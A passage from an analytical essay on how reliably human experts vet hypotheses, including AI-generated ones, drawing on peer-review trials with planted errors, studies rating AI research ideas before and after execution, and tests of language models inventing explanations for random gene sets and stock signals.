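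People with low scores can still know things that no one else does. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* by combining people's answers on BrainBench with those of three language models. They used 100 further pairs, with false versions written by GPT-4, on which the models scored only slightly higher than the experts. They converted each team member's answer to a number, positive for one version and negative for the other, and further from zero the more confident the member was. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to learn how much weight to give each member.

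Every team of models got better when a person joined it, and a team of one person and one model also beat a team of two models. The people and the models found different pairs difficult, so one could often correct the other's mistakes. In the original study by Luo and colleagues, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for a model averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models.

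However, teams with a person reliably beat teams of models only when Yáñez and colleagues took into account how sure each member was, as well as what each chose. They also picked the three models partly because these weren't the strongest available, since a model that is rarely wrong gains little from help. So the experiment shows that experts' judgments contain real information, but not that adding an expert would improve a much stronger model today.

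### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have for decades tested their reviewers in a different way, by sending them a paper with serious mistakes inserted and counting how many they report. This is closer to vetting in one respect, because the reviewers read a single document and recommend what to do with it.

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn ran an early trial, summarized in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, in which they added eight areas of weakness to a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and no one commented on more than five. The trial mainly tested two popular reforms, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference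 to how many weaknesses reviewers found.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and included ten major errors and thirteen minor ones. The 203 reviewers who responded, all from an emergency medicine journal, found about a third of the major errors on average. 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusion, which is the most important problem to notice when vetting hypotheses.

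Of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation, 15 wanted to accept the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 117 wanted to reject it. The false acceptance rate was therefore 8% if only outright acceptance counts, and 41% if revisions count too. The second figure matches the one calculated from BrainBench by coincidence. Which rate is more useful depends on the decision. An editor who asks for revisions hasn't accepted the paper yet, but a funder who agrees to pay for an experiment once certain points are fixed has more or less accepted the proposal.

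The largest of the three trials took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published reports of randomized trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. The reports covered ways of organizing medical work, such as keeping records, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

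Reviewers differ widely in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on problems in academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, which is large for an average of 2.58. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), nearly a quarter of reviewers in a trial with nine planted errors found one or none. A hypothesis sent to one of these reviewers gets almost no scrutiny of its methods.

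The reviewers found some errors much more often than others. They most often reported biased randomization, in which the way patients were assigned to treatments favored one group. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors in how the study related to its context. This is a bad sign for hypotheses assembled from the literature, where many of the possible faults lie in how the argument uses earlier work.

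### What the error counts do and don't measure

A reviewer who doesn't report an error hasn't necessarily missed it. One reviewer in the test with eight planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper was probably beyond saving, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more. This review scored three out of eight in the trial, although its verdict on the paper was correct.

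Schroter and colleagues recognized the same problem, and their data on recommendations partly avoid it. They considered the papers so poor that rejection was the most appropriate response. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out afterward. So between 30% and 42% did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors. That is a much better result than the 29% error-detection rate might suggest, because a reviewer needs to find only one fatal error to reject a paper.

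But nine major errors is a lot. A hypothesis with a good explanation and a single broken step gives the reviewer one chance to notice. Suppose that reviewers catch such a flaw 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and that half of all proposals have one. A clean review then lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

Two clean reviews would lower it to 33% if the reviewers worked independently and were equally likely to catch any flaw. In practice, a second review lowers it less, because some kinds of error are hard for everyone to catch.

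How often experts miss errors matters when they report finding nothing wrong in AI output. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents work on problems in optimization and physical science. The agents produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. That is strong evidence for results that a computer has proved step by step. For the other results, it depends on how many errors their checking would have caught, which they could measure by planting errors in the material.

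The volume of material is also a problem. *BMJ* reviewers had three weeks for each paper and saw only three papers over most of a year, but they still spent less time on the third than on the first two. Someone who has to review thirty AI proposals in a week will probably be less careful than the reviewers in these trials.

### Training reviewers

The *BMJ* trial also tested whether teaching reviewers what to look for would help them miss less. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a full day of face-to-face training and mailed another a self-taught package. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a randomized trial. A third group got no training. All three groups received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

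On the second paper, untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the training day and 3.14 for those with the training package. Training helped, but people who had just studied how to assess a randomized trial still missed about two thirds of the major errors in one. About four fifths of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. Editors' ratings of the reviews differed between groups by at most 0.29 points on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. On the third paper, the difference in errors found was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

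Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and similarly found that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results.

Choosing better reviewers is also hard. In the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues reported that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, and that scores declined with age between 30 and 50. But in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal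 predicted quality. Both studies relied on ratings by editors and journal staff or authors, who can tell whether a review is thorough and constructive but may not know which errors it missed.

The longest-lasting effect of the *BMJ* training was on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 92% of those who had the self-taught package. On the third, the figures were 74% and 91%, although it was no longer clear that the trained reviewers were better at finding errors. The package seems to have made reviewers more willing to recommend rejection without a lasting improvement in their ability to find errors, which looks more like a change in decision criterion than in discriminability.

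The trial by Schroter and colleagues can't show whether training made reviewers better at finding flaws or only harsher, because all three papers deserved rejection and a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. To tell the difference, the researchers would have had to include some sound papers and count how many the trained reviewers rejected. Few trials of peer review even use papers with known flaws. Of the 22 randomized trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, only two used manuscripts with errors added on purpose. The other 20 used ordinary submissions, whose errors no one knew in advance.

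## What experts' ratings of AI ideas measure

Researchers who study AI-generated ideas usually ask reviewers to score qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement, often from 1 to 10. They seldom ask whether an idea is true. These scores alone can't give a false acceptance rate, because the reviewers haven't accepted or rejected anything and no one knows which ideas are true. The scores would still help with vetting if they predicted results.

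In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked professors to rate 25 hypotheses about what makes an online argument persuasive. The hypotheses came from ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them on existing data. The professors rated 88% of them as moderately or strongly novel and 70% as worth pursuing, but a false hypothesis can also be novel and worth pursuing. To assess whether ExperiGen's hypotheses were true, the researchers relied on statistical tests, a check by data scientists and an experiment with a consumer brand. The experiment found a large effect, but it tested different hypotheses, about what makes people fill in a sign-up form, so it can't show whether the ones the professors favored were true.

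### Scores before and after people tried the ideas

The best evidence on whether ratings predict results comes from two Stanford studies. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since surpassed, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, so the writing wouldn't reveal which were human. The 79 expert reviewers spent about half an hour on each review.

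On average, reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 to 4.55), but the overall scores were close (4.85 and 4.68). The human ideas were generally not the writers' best. Most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Expected effectiveness, or how well the reviewer thought the proposed method would work, was the closest measure to a judgment of truth, and it correlated less strongly with the overall score (0.64) than excitement or novelty did. Someone who picked ideas by overall score would therefore have picked mainly the exciting ones.

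In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

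| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but none of the final differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

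Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be due to luck. In the first study, the 49 AI ideas averaged 5.48 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people carried out averaged 6.00. The human ideas averaged 5.10, and the 19 that people carried out averaged 4.83. If some of this difference came from how lenient the reviewers were, the AI ideas' scores should fall and the human ideas' scores should rise when new reviewers judge them. Measured from the averages for all the ideas, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones, which is a smaller gap than the 1.9 and 0.1 in the table but still a large one.

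Averages also don't show whether reviewers could pick out the better ideas within each group. Si and colleagues checked this by calculating the correlation between each idea's scores before and after. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For the overall score, it was −0.09 and 0.16. The AI ideas that reviewers had first rated most exciting tended to get slightly lower excitement scores afterward (−0.32). So the first scores barely predicted which ideas would do well.

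With so few ideas, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the first scores could still be moderately useful predictors. But those scores also varied too much between reviewers to predict anything well. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether one group's best and worst quarters matched the other's scores. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

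### Why a lower score does not make a hypothesis false

A fall in novelty or excitement scores is weak evidence about whether an idea is true. Reviewers of a finished paper may have found an earlier paper with the same idea, or been bored by the results. Even the effectiveness scores are hard to compare, because the question changed. Reviewers first guessed how well a method would work. Afterward, they compared its results with those of established methods, on a scale where 3 meant mostly on par and 5 meant mixed results. The AI ideas averaged 4.13, between the two, so the typical method probably brought little improvement. The average doesn't show how many of the 24 methods failed, and the published scores don't include that count.

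Reviewers marked ideas down for different kinds of reasons. One lowered the score of an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy, which is evidence against the idea. Another complained that a method needed too much computing power, which makes it less useful but doesn't mean it fails. Other complaints were about missing comparisons or too little analysis, which a better experiment could have fixed without changing the idea.

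Sometimes the people carrying out an idea weakened its test. An AI proposal on cultural differences in language had excited a reviewer because native speakers would judge the results. To save time and money, the researcher assigned to it used a language model as the judge instead. A later reviewer objected that no one could tell whether the results had improved, and the score fell even though the hypothesis had not been tested. Researchers replaced human judges in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without those six and still found that scores fell significantly more for AI ideas.

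The early scores also had a more basic problem because some reviewers had assumed that the idea would work. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict but that, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference. In the rule for deciding whether to test a link, *pV* > *K*, this reviewer was estimating *V*, the value of the link if it is true, and leaving out *p*, the probability that it is true. A high score based on *V* alone can be reasonable even if the idea later fails.

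### What "probability" meant in a survey of scientists

A much larger survey did nominally ask about truth, through a rating of probability. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the research question and some background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. That model and 25 others then proposed answers. Each participating author rated five of these hypotheses about their own research question. They scored each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they would be to study it in a new paper.

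About 6% of the invited authors (6,749 people) took part, and 5,259 of them gave Bao and colleagues 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Of probability, feasibility and novelty, probability was the most strongly related to willingness to pursue an idea. When an author rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another that was otherwise alike, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. The difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

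Bao and colleagues' instructions defined probability as "how believable the hypotheses sound, based on existing knowledge or internal logic", and added that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". This is almost exactly what plausibility means, so the results don't establish that scientists choose the hypotheses most likely to be true. To check that participants understood, the researchers asked whether it is more probable that regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that drinking two liters of soda a day improves older adults' memory, which anyone can answer correctly by choosing the more familiar claim.

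The descriptions of the scores also mixed probability with coherence and logic. A 5 meant that the hypothesis was equally likely to be true or false, while a 1 meant that it was incoherent, logically flawed and very likely to be false. A coherent hypothesis that is almost certainly false has no obvious place on this scale, and language models are good at writing coherent hypotheses. For example, a specialist in the 1990s could have followed the instructions and given a high score to the idea that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, which was coherent even though later trials did not support it.

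Authors also rated a hypothesis as more probable if it resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a program that compares the meanings of texts and gives identical ones a score of 1. For each 0.1 increase in resemblance, probability ratings were about a third of a point higher and novelty ratings about a third of a point lower. Authors were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled theirs, even after the researchers accounted for all three ratings.

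This could be a bias toward the familiar, since a reviewer with a favorite theory might well accept a false link that fits it. It could also reflect knowledge, because the reviewers had already studied the question. If their results supported their own hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true. Telling knowledge from bias would require testing the hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any experimental results. The ratings are good evidence of what thousands of scientists find plausible, but they don't show how often those scientists are right.

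Willingness to pursue an idea is an even less direct measure of whether it is true. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, although both groups rated them about the same for novelty, feasibility and probability. The highly cited scientists may have had less time, or plenty of ideas of their own. All the raters knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so a dislike of AI could have lowered any of the scores.

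### Few AI hypotheses predict that nothing will happen

The survey also revealed a gap in what reviewers see. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, relation or difference. Almost every study that uses statistics includes one as a formality, but Bao and colleagues counted only those that the researchers expected to be true, such as a prediction that being bilingual makes no difference to a mental skill once family income is taken into account.

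The authors predicted a null result in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4%. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, the authors predicted a null result in 103. Of the models tested on that sample, a small version of Llama 3.1 predicted the most, with 33, and OpenAI's o3 predicted two. Giving the models the paper's introduction, without the sentences that revealed the authors' hypotheses, made no consistent difference. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted a null result, none of the models did.

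Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the literature, since scientists publish positive findings more readily than null ones. The instructions may have contributed too, because they called for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, which could lead a model that has learned what journals publish to avoid nulls. The authors may also have had the advantage of seeing early results before settling on a null. All the models compared are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

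One of the study's examples asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party over a period such as six months. The human authors predicted no change, reasoning that partisan dislike comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce the dislike. The reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce the dislike among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones. If the human authors were right, both AI hypotheses were false. A reviewer who had to choose the better of the two would then be choosing a false hypothesis, which might look well supported simply because it was preferred to the other.

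Ranking hypotheses against one another therefore can't reveal that all of them are false. Since even human authors seldom propose nulls, a reviewer can't rely on a colleague's list to include one either. The reviewer has to consider the possibility of no effect separately for each link, including links with a convincing mechanism. (An AI judge may not make up for the omission, since the ones that Bao and colleagues tested rarely gave low scores.)

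### When the same scientist rates the same idea twice

Experts can rate the same idea differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas each time came from AI. The seventh, a control, was a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the researcher's field, and it was the same on both occasions. No one told the researchers that an idea would return. They answered nine questions about each idea, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

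The control idea's average score for overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have moved. The title's claim of a drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general rise in scores. There is much firmer evidence that individual scores are unstable. The test–retest reliability was 0.59, meaning roughly 40% of the variation in the control scores came from people disagreeing with their own earlier rating.

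Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score has to change by about 4.4 points before we can be confident that their opinion has changed. Suppose a foundation funds every idea scoring at least 6, and a reviewer would give an idea 7 on average. If the reviewer's scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues found, about 1.6 points, the idea would miss the cutoff about a quarter of the time. Reliability was moderate for questions about originality and effectiveness but poor for clarity, which is surprising because the text of the control hadn't changed.

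This variation makes reviewers less able to tell true links from false ones, but it can't fully explain why the Stanford ratings predicted so little. Even if a score measured exactly the right thing, a reliability of 0.59 would limit its correlation with the outcome to √0.59, about 0.77. That is far above the correlations in the Stanford study, although disagreement between reviewers would lower the limit further. Averaging several people's scores removes some of the noise, but the average still won't measure truth if they are all rating something else.

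Without the control idea, Zhang and colleagues might also have reported that their AI system had improved. Between the two rounds, they adjusted the system's way of choosing ideas to match the first set of human ratings. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged control gained 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on the control, the researchers found no sign of improvement, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

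### What a rating form should ask

It only makes sense to ask whether a claim is true if some result could contradict it. "Ripasudil is promising for macular degeneration" is too vague, because almost no result would rule it out. "Ripasudil will make retinal cells from human donors swallow at least 50% more debris than untreated cells" can be tested, because it specifies the cells, the comparison and the size of the effect.

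The form can then ask for the probability of each result, as a percentage. For a trial of estrogen to prevent dementia, reviewers could divide 100% among less dementia, no clear difference and more dementia. A reviewer who believed the theory might answer 60, 30 and 10. This makes reviewers consider the null and the opposite effect, which a single plausibility score does not. Reviewers can also give a coherent hypothesis a very low probability. If earlier tests suggest a base rate for the system's proposals, the form should include it. If only one in ten of the system's links has held up in tests, reviewers who give its new links an average probability of 60% are probably too generous.

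Review forms should ask about the value of the answer and the cost of the test separately from whether the link is true. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a link has a 10% chance of being true, that knowing it was true would be worth $2 million, and that the test would cost $100,000. The expected value is $200,000, more than the test costs, so the reviewer should recommend the test while recording that the link is probably false. If the form asked only for an overall score, the same reviewer might give the link a 7, and a later reader could mistake that for confidence that the link is true.

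Adding the scores for novelty and probability is misleading because the total doesn't show which one is high. An idea that scores 8 for novelty and 3 for probability has the same total as one with the scores reversed, but the first is probably false and the second is probably obvious. Novelty can be useful for deciding what to fund, but it may be evidence against a link being true, since Yang and Shi found that asking models for more novel claims led to fewer true ones.

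A few other questions would make the percentages easier to interpret:

- Which step in the argument is most likely to fail, and what result would show that it had?
- Have you seen any data on this link, published or not?
- Does the link resemble a hypothesis that you have proposed or worked on?

The last two would help separate knowledge from familiarity, which the survey of preprint authors couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues also recommend including repeated ideas in each round and reporting how stable the ratings are. They used only one repeated idea per person, to keep the survey short, and say that several would give a better estimate.

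Asking reviewers how likely a link is to be true won't give them knowledge they lack. A neuroscientist who can barely tell real results from altered ones will probably estimate this poorly too. But once the links have been tested, anyone can check whether the ones a reviewer rated at 70% were true about 70% of the time, whereas no experiment can show that a score of 7 for excitement was wrong.

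## Why a good explanation can be written for almost any link

A reviewer who has to assign a probability to a link usually starts by reading the case for it. Most of that case is an explanation, for example, that the drug blocks an enzyme, the enzyme controls a process, and the process goes wrong in the disease. The explanation should change the reviewer's mind less if someone could easily have written an equally good one if the link were false.

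### The weight of an explanation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let E stand for the fact that the reviewer has received a convincing explanation. Then

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(E | link true) / P(E | link false)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It plays the same role here that H/F plays for a reviewer's acceptances. If it equals 1, the explanation leaves the odds where they were, however well it reads.

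Suppose that 10% of a system's proposed links are true. A careful specialist can write a convincing explanation for 90% of true links and 30% of false ones. A true link is then three times as likely as a false one to have a convincing explanation (0.9/0.3), so reading one raises the odds that the link is true from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. A more fluent writer can write a convincing explanation for 95% of true links, but also for 90% of false ones. The ratio is then about 1.06 (0.95/0.9), and reading the explanation raises the probability from 10% to 10.5%.

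| Writer | True links explained | False links explained | Probability after an explanation | Probability if the writer finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful specialist | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Fluent writer | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

The fluent writer is better at explaining true links, but the fluent writer's explanations are nearly useless as evidence of which links are true. The specialist's failures are informative too, because if someone who can explain nine in ten true links can't explain a link, it is very likely false.

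What E includes matters. The case for ripasudil included an experiment in which blocking rho kinase made cells from human donors swallow more. That experiment could have come out differently, so its result is evidence. The sentences that connect the result to macular degeneration are much weaker evidence if a writer could have connected almost any result to the disease. Even a fact counts for less when the writer chose it from thousands of papers, because a long enough search will find support for many false links.

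The percentages for the two writers are invented, but researchers have tried to find out how high the denominator can be by writing explanations for things they knew had no such explanation.

### Stories for simulated flies

Biologists who want to know how a species adapted often scan its DNA for signs of recent natural selection. A helpful mutation that spreads quickly leaves an unusual pattern of variation in the DNA around it. The scan lists genes near such patterns, and the researchers look up what those genes do. If the functions make sense for the species, people tend to take that as evidence that the scan worked.

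In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) simulated 100 samples of 40 X chromosomes from a fruit fly population without natural selection, where gene variants spread or vanished purely by chance. They modeled the population's history on that of European flies, including a sharp fall in numbers. They then laid the real map of fly genes over the simulated chromosomes, ran a widely used program that scans for signs of selection at 10,000 points in each sample, and kept the top-scoring 0.5% of points. These fell in or near 43 genes on average, all false positives.

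A second program then checked whether any biological function was unusually common in each list of genes. In 77 of the 100 lists, at least one function was statistically significant, and the average was about five significant functions per list. When Pavlidis and colleagues analyzed DNA from real flies in North Carolina in the same way, they found nine, well within the range of the simulations.

Finally, they took the three top-scoring genes from one simulated sample, in which selection had not acted on any of the three. They searched the literature for reasons why selection might have favored these genes when flies moved from Africa to Europe. They found reasons for all three, based on facts about the genes from real papers. The activity of one gene responds to light and falls during starvation, and Europe has different daylight and habitats. Another affects the wings, and its protein interacts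 with the proteins of two genes that other researchers had reported to be under selection. The third responds to infection, and a new continent could well bring new diseases.

The 77% figure gives a rough estimate of how strongly a sensible function supports a claim of selection. Even if real selection always produced a significant function, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Finding such a function would then raise the probability of selection from 10% to about 13%.

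Some of that 77% comes from a flaw in the statistics. When Pavlidis and colleagues picked lists of 50 genes at random, only 34% of the lists had a significant function. The scan tends to pick genes that sit close together, and neighboring genes often have related functions, which makes those functions look unusually common. The three stories don't depend on this flaw, but they are only demonstrations, since no one asked other biologists how convincing they were.

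### Random genes and language models

The biologists had to spend some time in the literature to write those stories, whereas a language model can write one in seconds. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of whether models would write such stories for genes with nothing in common. The researchers gave five models some sets of genes that share a known function and other sets picked at random. Each model had to name the function, write an essay supporting the name, and state its confidence from 0 to 1. If its confidence was zero, it was supposed to answer "system of unrelated proteins".

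GPT-4 gave a confidence of zero for 87% of the random gene sets and at least medium confidence for 96% of the real ones. A name from GPT-4 was therefore decent evidence that the genes belonged together, with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.96/0.13, or about 7. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2) wrongly gave random sets confident ratings. All five models are now long out of date.

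A newer test had much worse results. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for up to five functions for each of 4,146 gene sets, then gradually replaced the genes with random ones. At every stage, even when all the genes were random, GPT-4o proposed at least 99% of the maximum number of functions. Its average confidence fell only from 0.75 to 0.69.

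The choice of model may not explain the difference, because Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions, and asking for up to five functions encourages a model to give five. So the wording of the request can raise the denominator. Models given the same request also differ. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". Overall, 33.6% of the answers were made up, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time.

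Tan and colleagues also built a statistical test of whether descriptions of the listed genes match the proposed function better than descriptions of other genes do. GPT-4o's proposals passed 83.2% of the time with the original gene sets and 6.4% of the time with random genes. Passing the test thus has a likelihood ratio of 13, which would raise a probability of 10% to 59%. The test could detect that most of the proposals for random genes were unsupported, though GPT-4o's confidence scores did little to indicate this.

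Cautious wording doesn't help readers spot false links either. *PathGround* (Ye, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 names biological pathways that the listed genes belong to. On 229 gene sets, 96.7% of its claims named a real pathway, but the genes supported only 70.8% of the claims. One set combined 15 genes from the cycle that cells use to release energy with three related to interferon, a protein that helps fight viruses. GPT-4.1 proposed "Interferon Signaling", a real pathway that contained only two of the listed genes. Its wording was cautious ("involved in" instead of "activates", for example) in 91.2% of the supported claims and 93.8% of the unsupported ones. The likelihood ratio for cautious wording is therefore 0.97, so readers can ignore it when judging whether a claim is supported.

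An explanation may even cite evidence that had no effect on the answer. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) reports that shuffling the biological sequences given to a model trained to reason about them left its accuracy unchanged at 84.7%. The model was apparently getting its answers mainly from something else in the question, so an explanation that cited the sequence would have given a reviewer very little information.

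### Four theories for every stock signal

HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, means explaining a result after seeing it and presenting the explanation as a prediction. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated it to show how easy it has become. They began with 31,460 signals, numbers calculated from companies' accounts that might predict their stock returns. Removing duplicates and signals with too little data left 17,074. In the simplest test, 7,102 of these predicted returns at the 5% significance level. Stricter tests, including an adjustment for six known influences on returns, left 183, and a comparison with more than 200 published predictors left 96.

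In the published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), Novy-Marx and Velikov had a language model write four complete papers for each of 95 signals. One paper explained the signal by the slow spread of information among investors, one by companies' production, one by people's consumption, and one by a theory the model chose. This produced 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. The models also gave the signals respectable names. In the 2025 version, the ratio of current assets to a standard measure of earnings became "Operating Liquidity Margin".

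The signals had passed demanding tests, so the experiment is poor evidence that the correlations are spurious. The theories are another matter. The model wrote a consumption theory for every signal because its instructions called for one, whether or not consumption had anything to do with that signal. The probability of getting the theory was the same either way, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. If only one of the four theories is right for each signal, at least 285 of the 380 papers explain a real pattern wrongly. (Several theories could each be partly right, in which case the number is lower.)

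Theories from human economists may not be worth much more. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who compared predictors from peer-reviewed papers with predictors found by data mining. Both kinds kept only about half their predictive power in new data. If the theories in the published papers had helped to pick out lasting patterns, those predictors would probably have held up better. Novy-Marx and Velikov add that journals encourage HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), because editors and reviewers often insist on an "economic story" for a new pattern.

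A wrong explanation can also come with a useful prediction. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), a language model suggested corrections to a simple statistical model of protein production and gave biochemical reasons for them. The corrections raised the share of variation explained from 41% to 65%. When the researchers swapped the names of the variables, the language model gave reasons based on the wrong biochemistry, yet its corrections still raised the share to 49%. Two human raters flagged 80 of 100 such explanations as inconsistent with the true variables. A reviewer who saw only the improved predictions might have taken them as support for the wrong biochemistry.

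### Three million correlations by chance

Novy-Marx and Velikov filtered their signals strictly before anyone explained them. Without such filtering, chance alone supplies an enormous number of patterns to explain. Vigen (2024), in *spurious scholar*, compared 25,156 variables with one another, from air pollution in Chicago to the number of hot dogs eaten by a contest champion. The number of different pairs is

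25,156 × 25,155 / 2 = 316,399,590

(Vigen gives a figure of 632,824,336, which counts each pair twice and also pairs each variable with itself.) A p-value below 0.01 should occur by chance in 1% of unrelated pairs, so about 3.2 million pairs would pass even if none of the variables were related. The real number is probably higher because Vigen's data are mostly yearly, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same decade will be correlated.

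Vigen had a language model write papers about some of these correlations, and the site has 4,731 of them. One links American cheese consumption to nuclear power generation in China, with a correlation of 0.947. The papers are silly because Vigen asked for silly ones, and he says they could have sounded more realistic.

Suppose one pair in 10,000 has a real relation and the test detects all of these. Passing at p < 0.01 then multiplies the odds that a pair is real by 100, so about 1% of the pairs that pass are real. If a model can write a good explanation for every pair that passes, about 1% of the explained pairs are real too. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) makes the general point that a finding is less likely to be true when a field tests more relationships and preselects them less.

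### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

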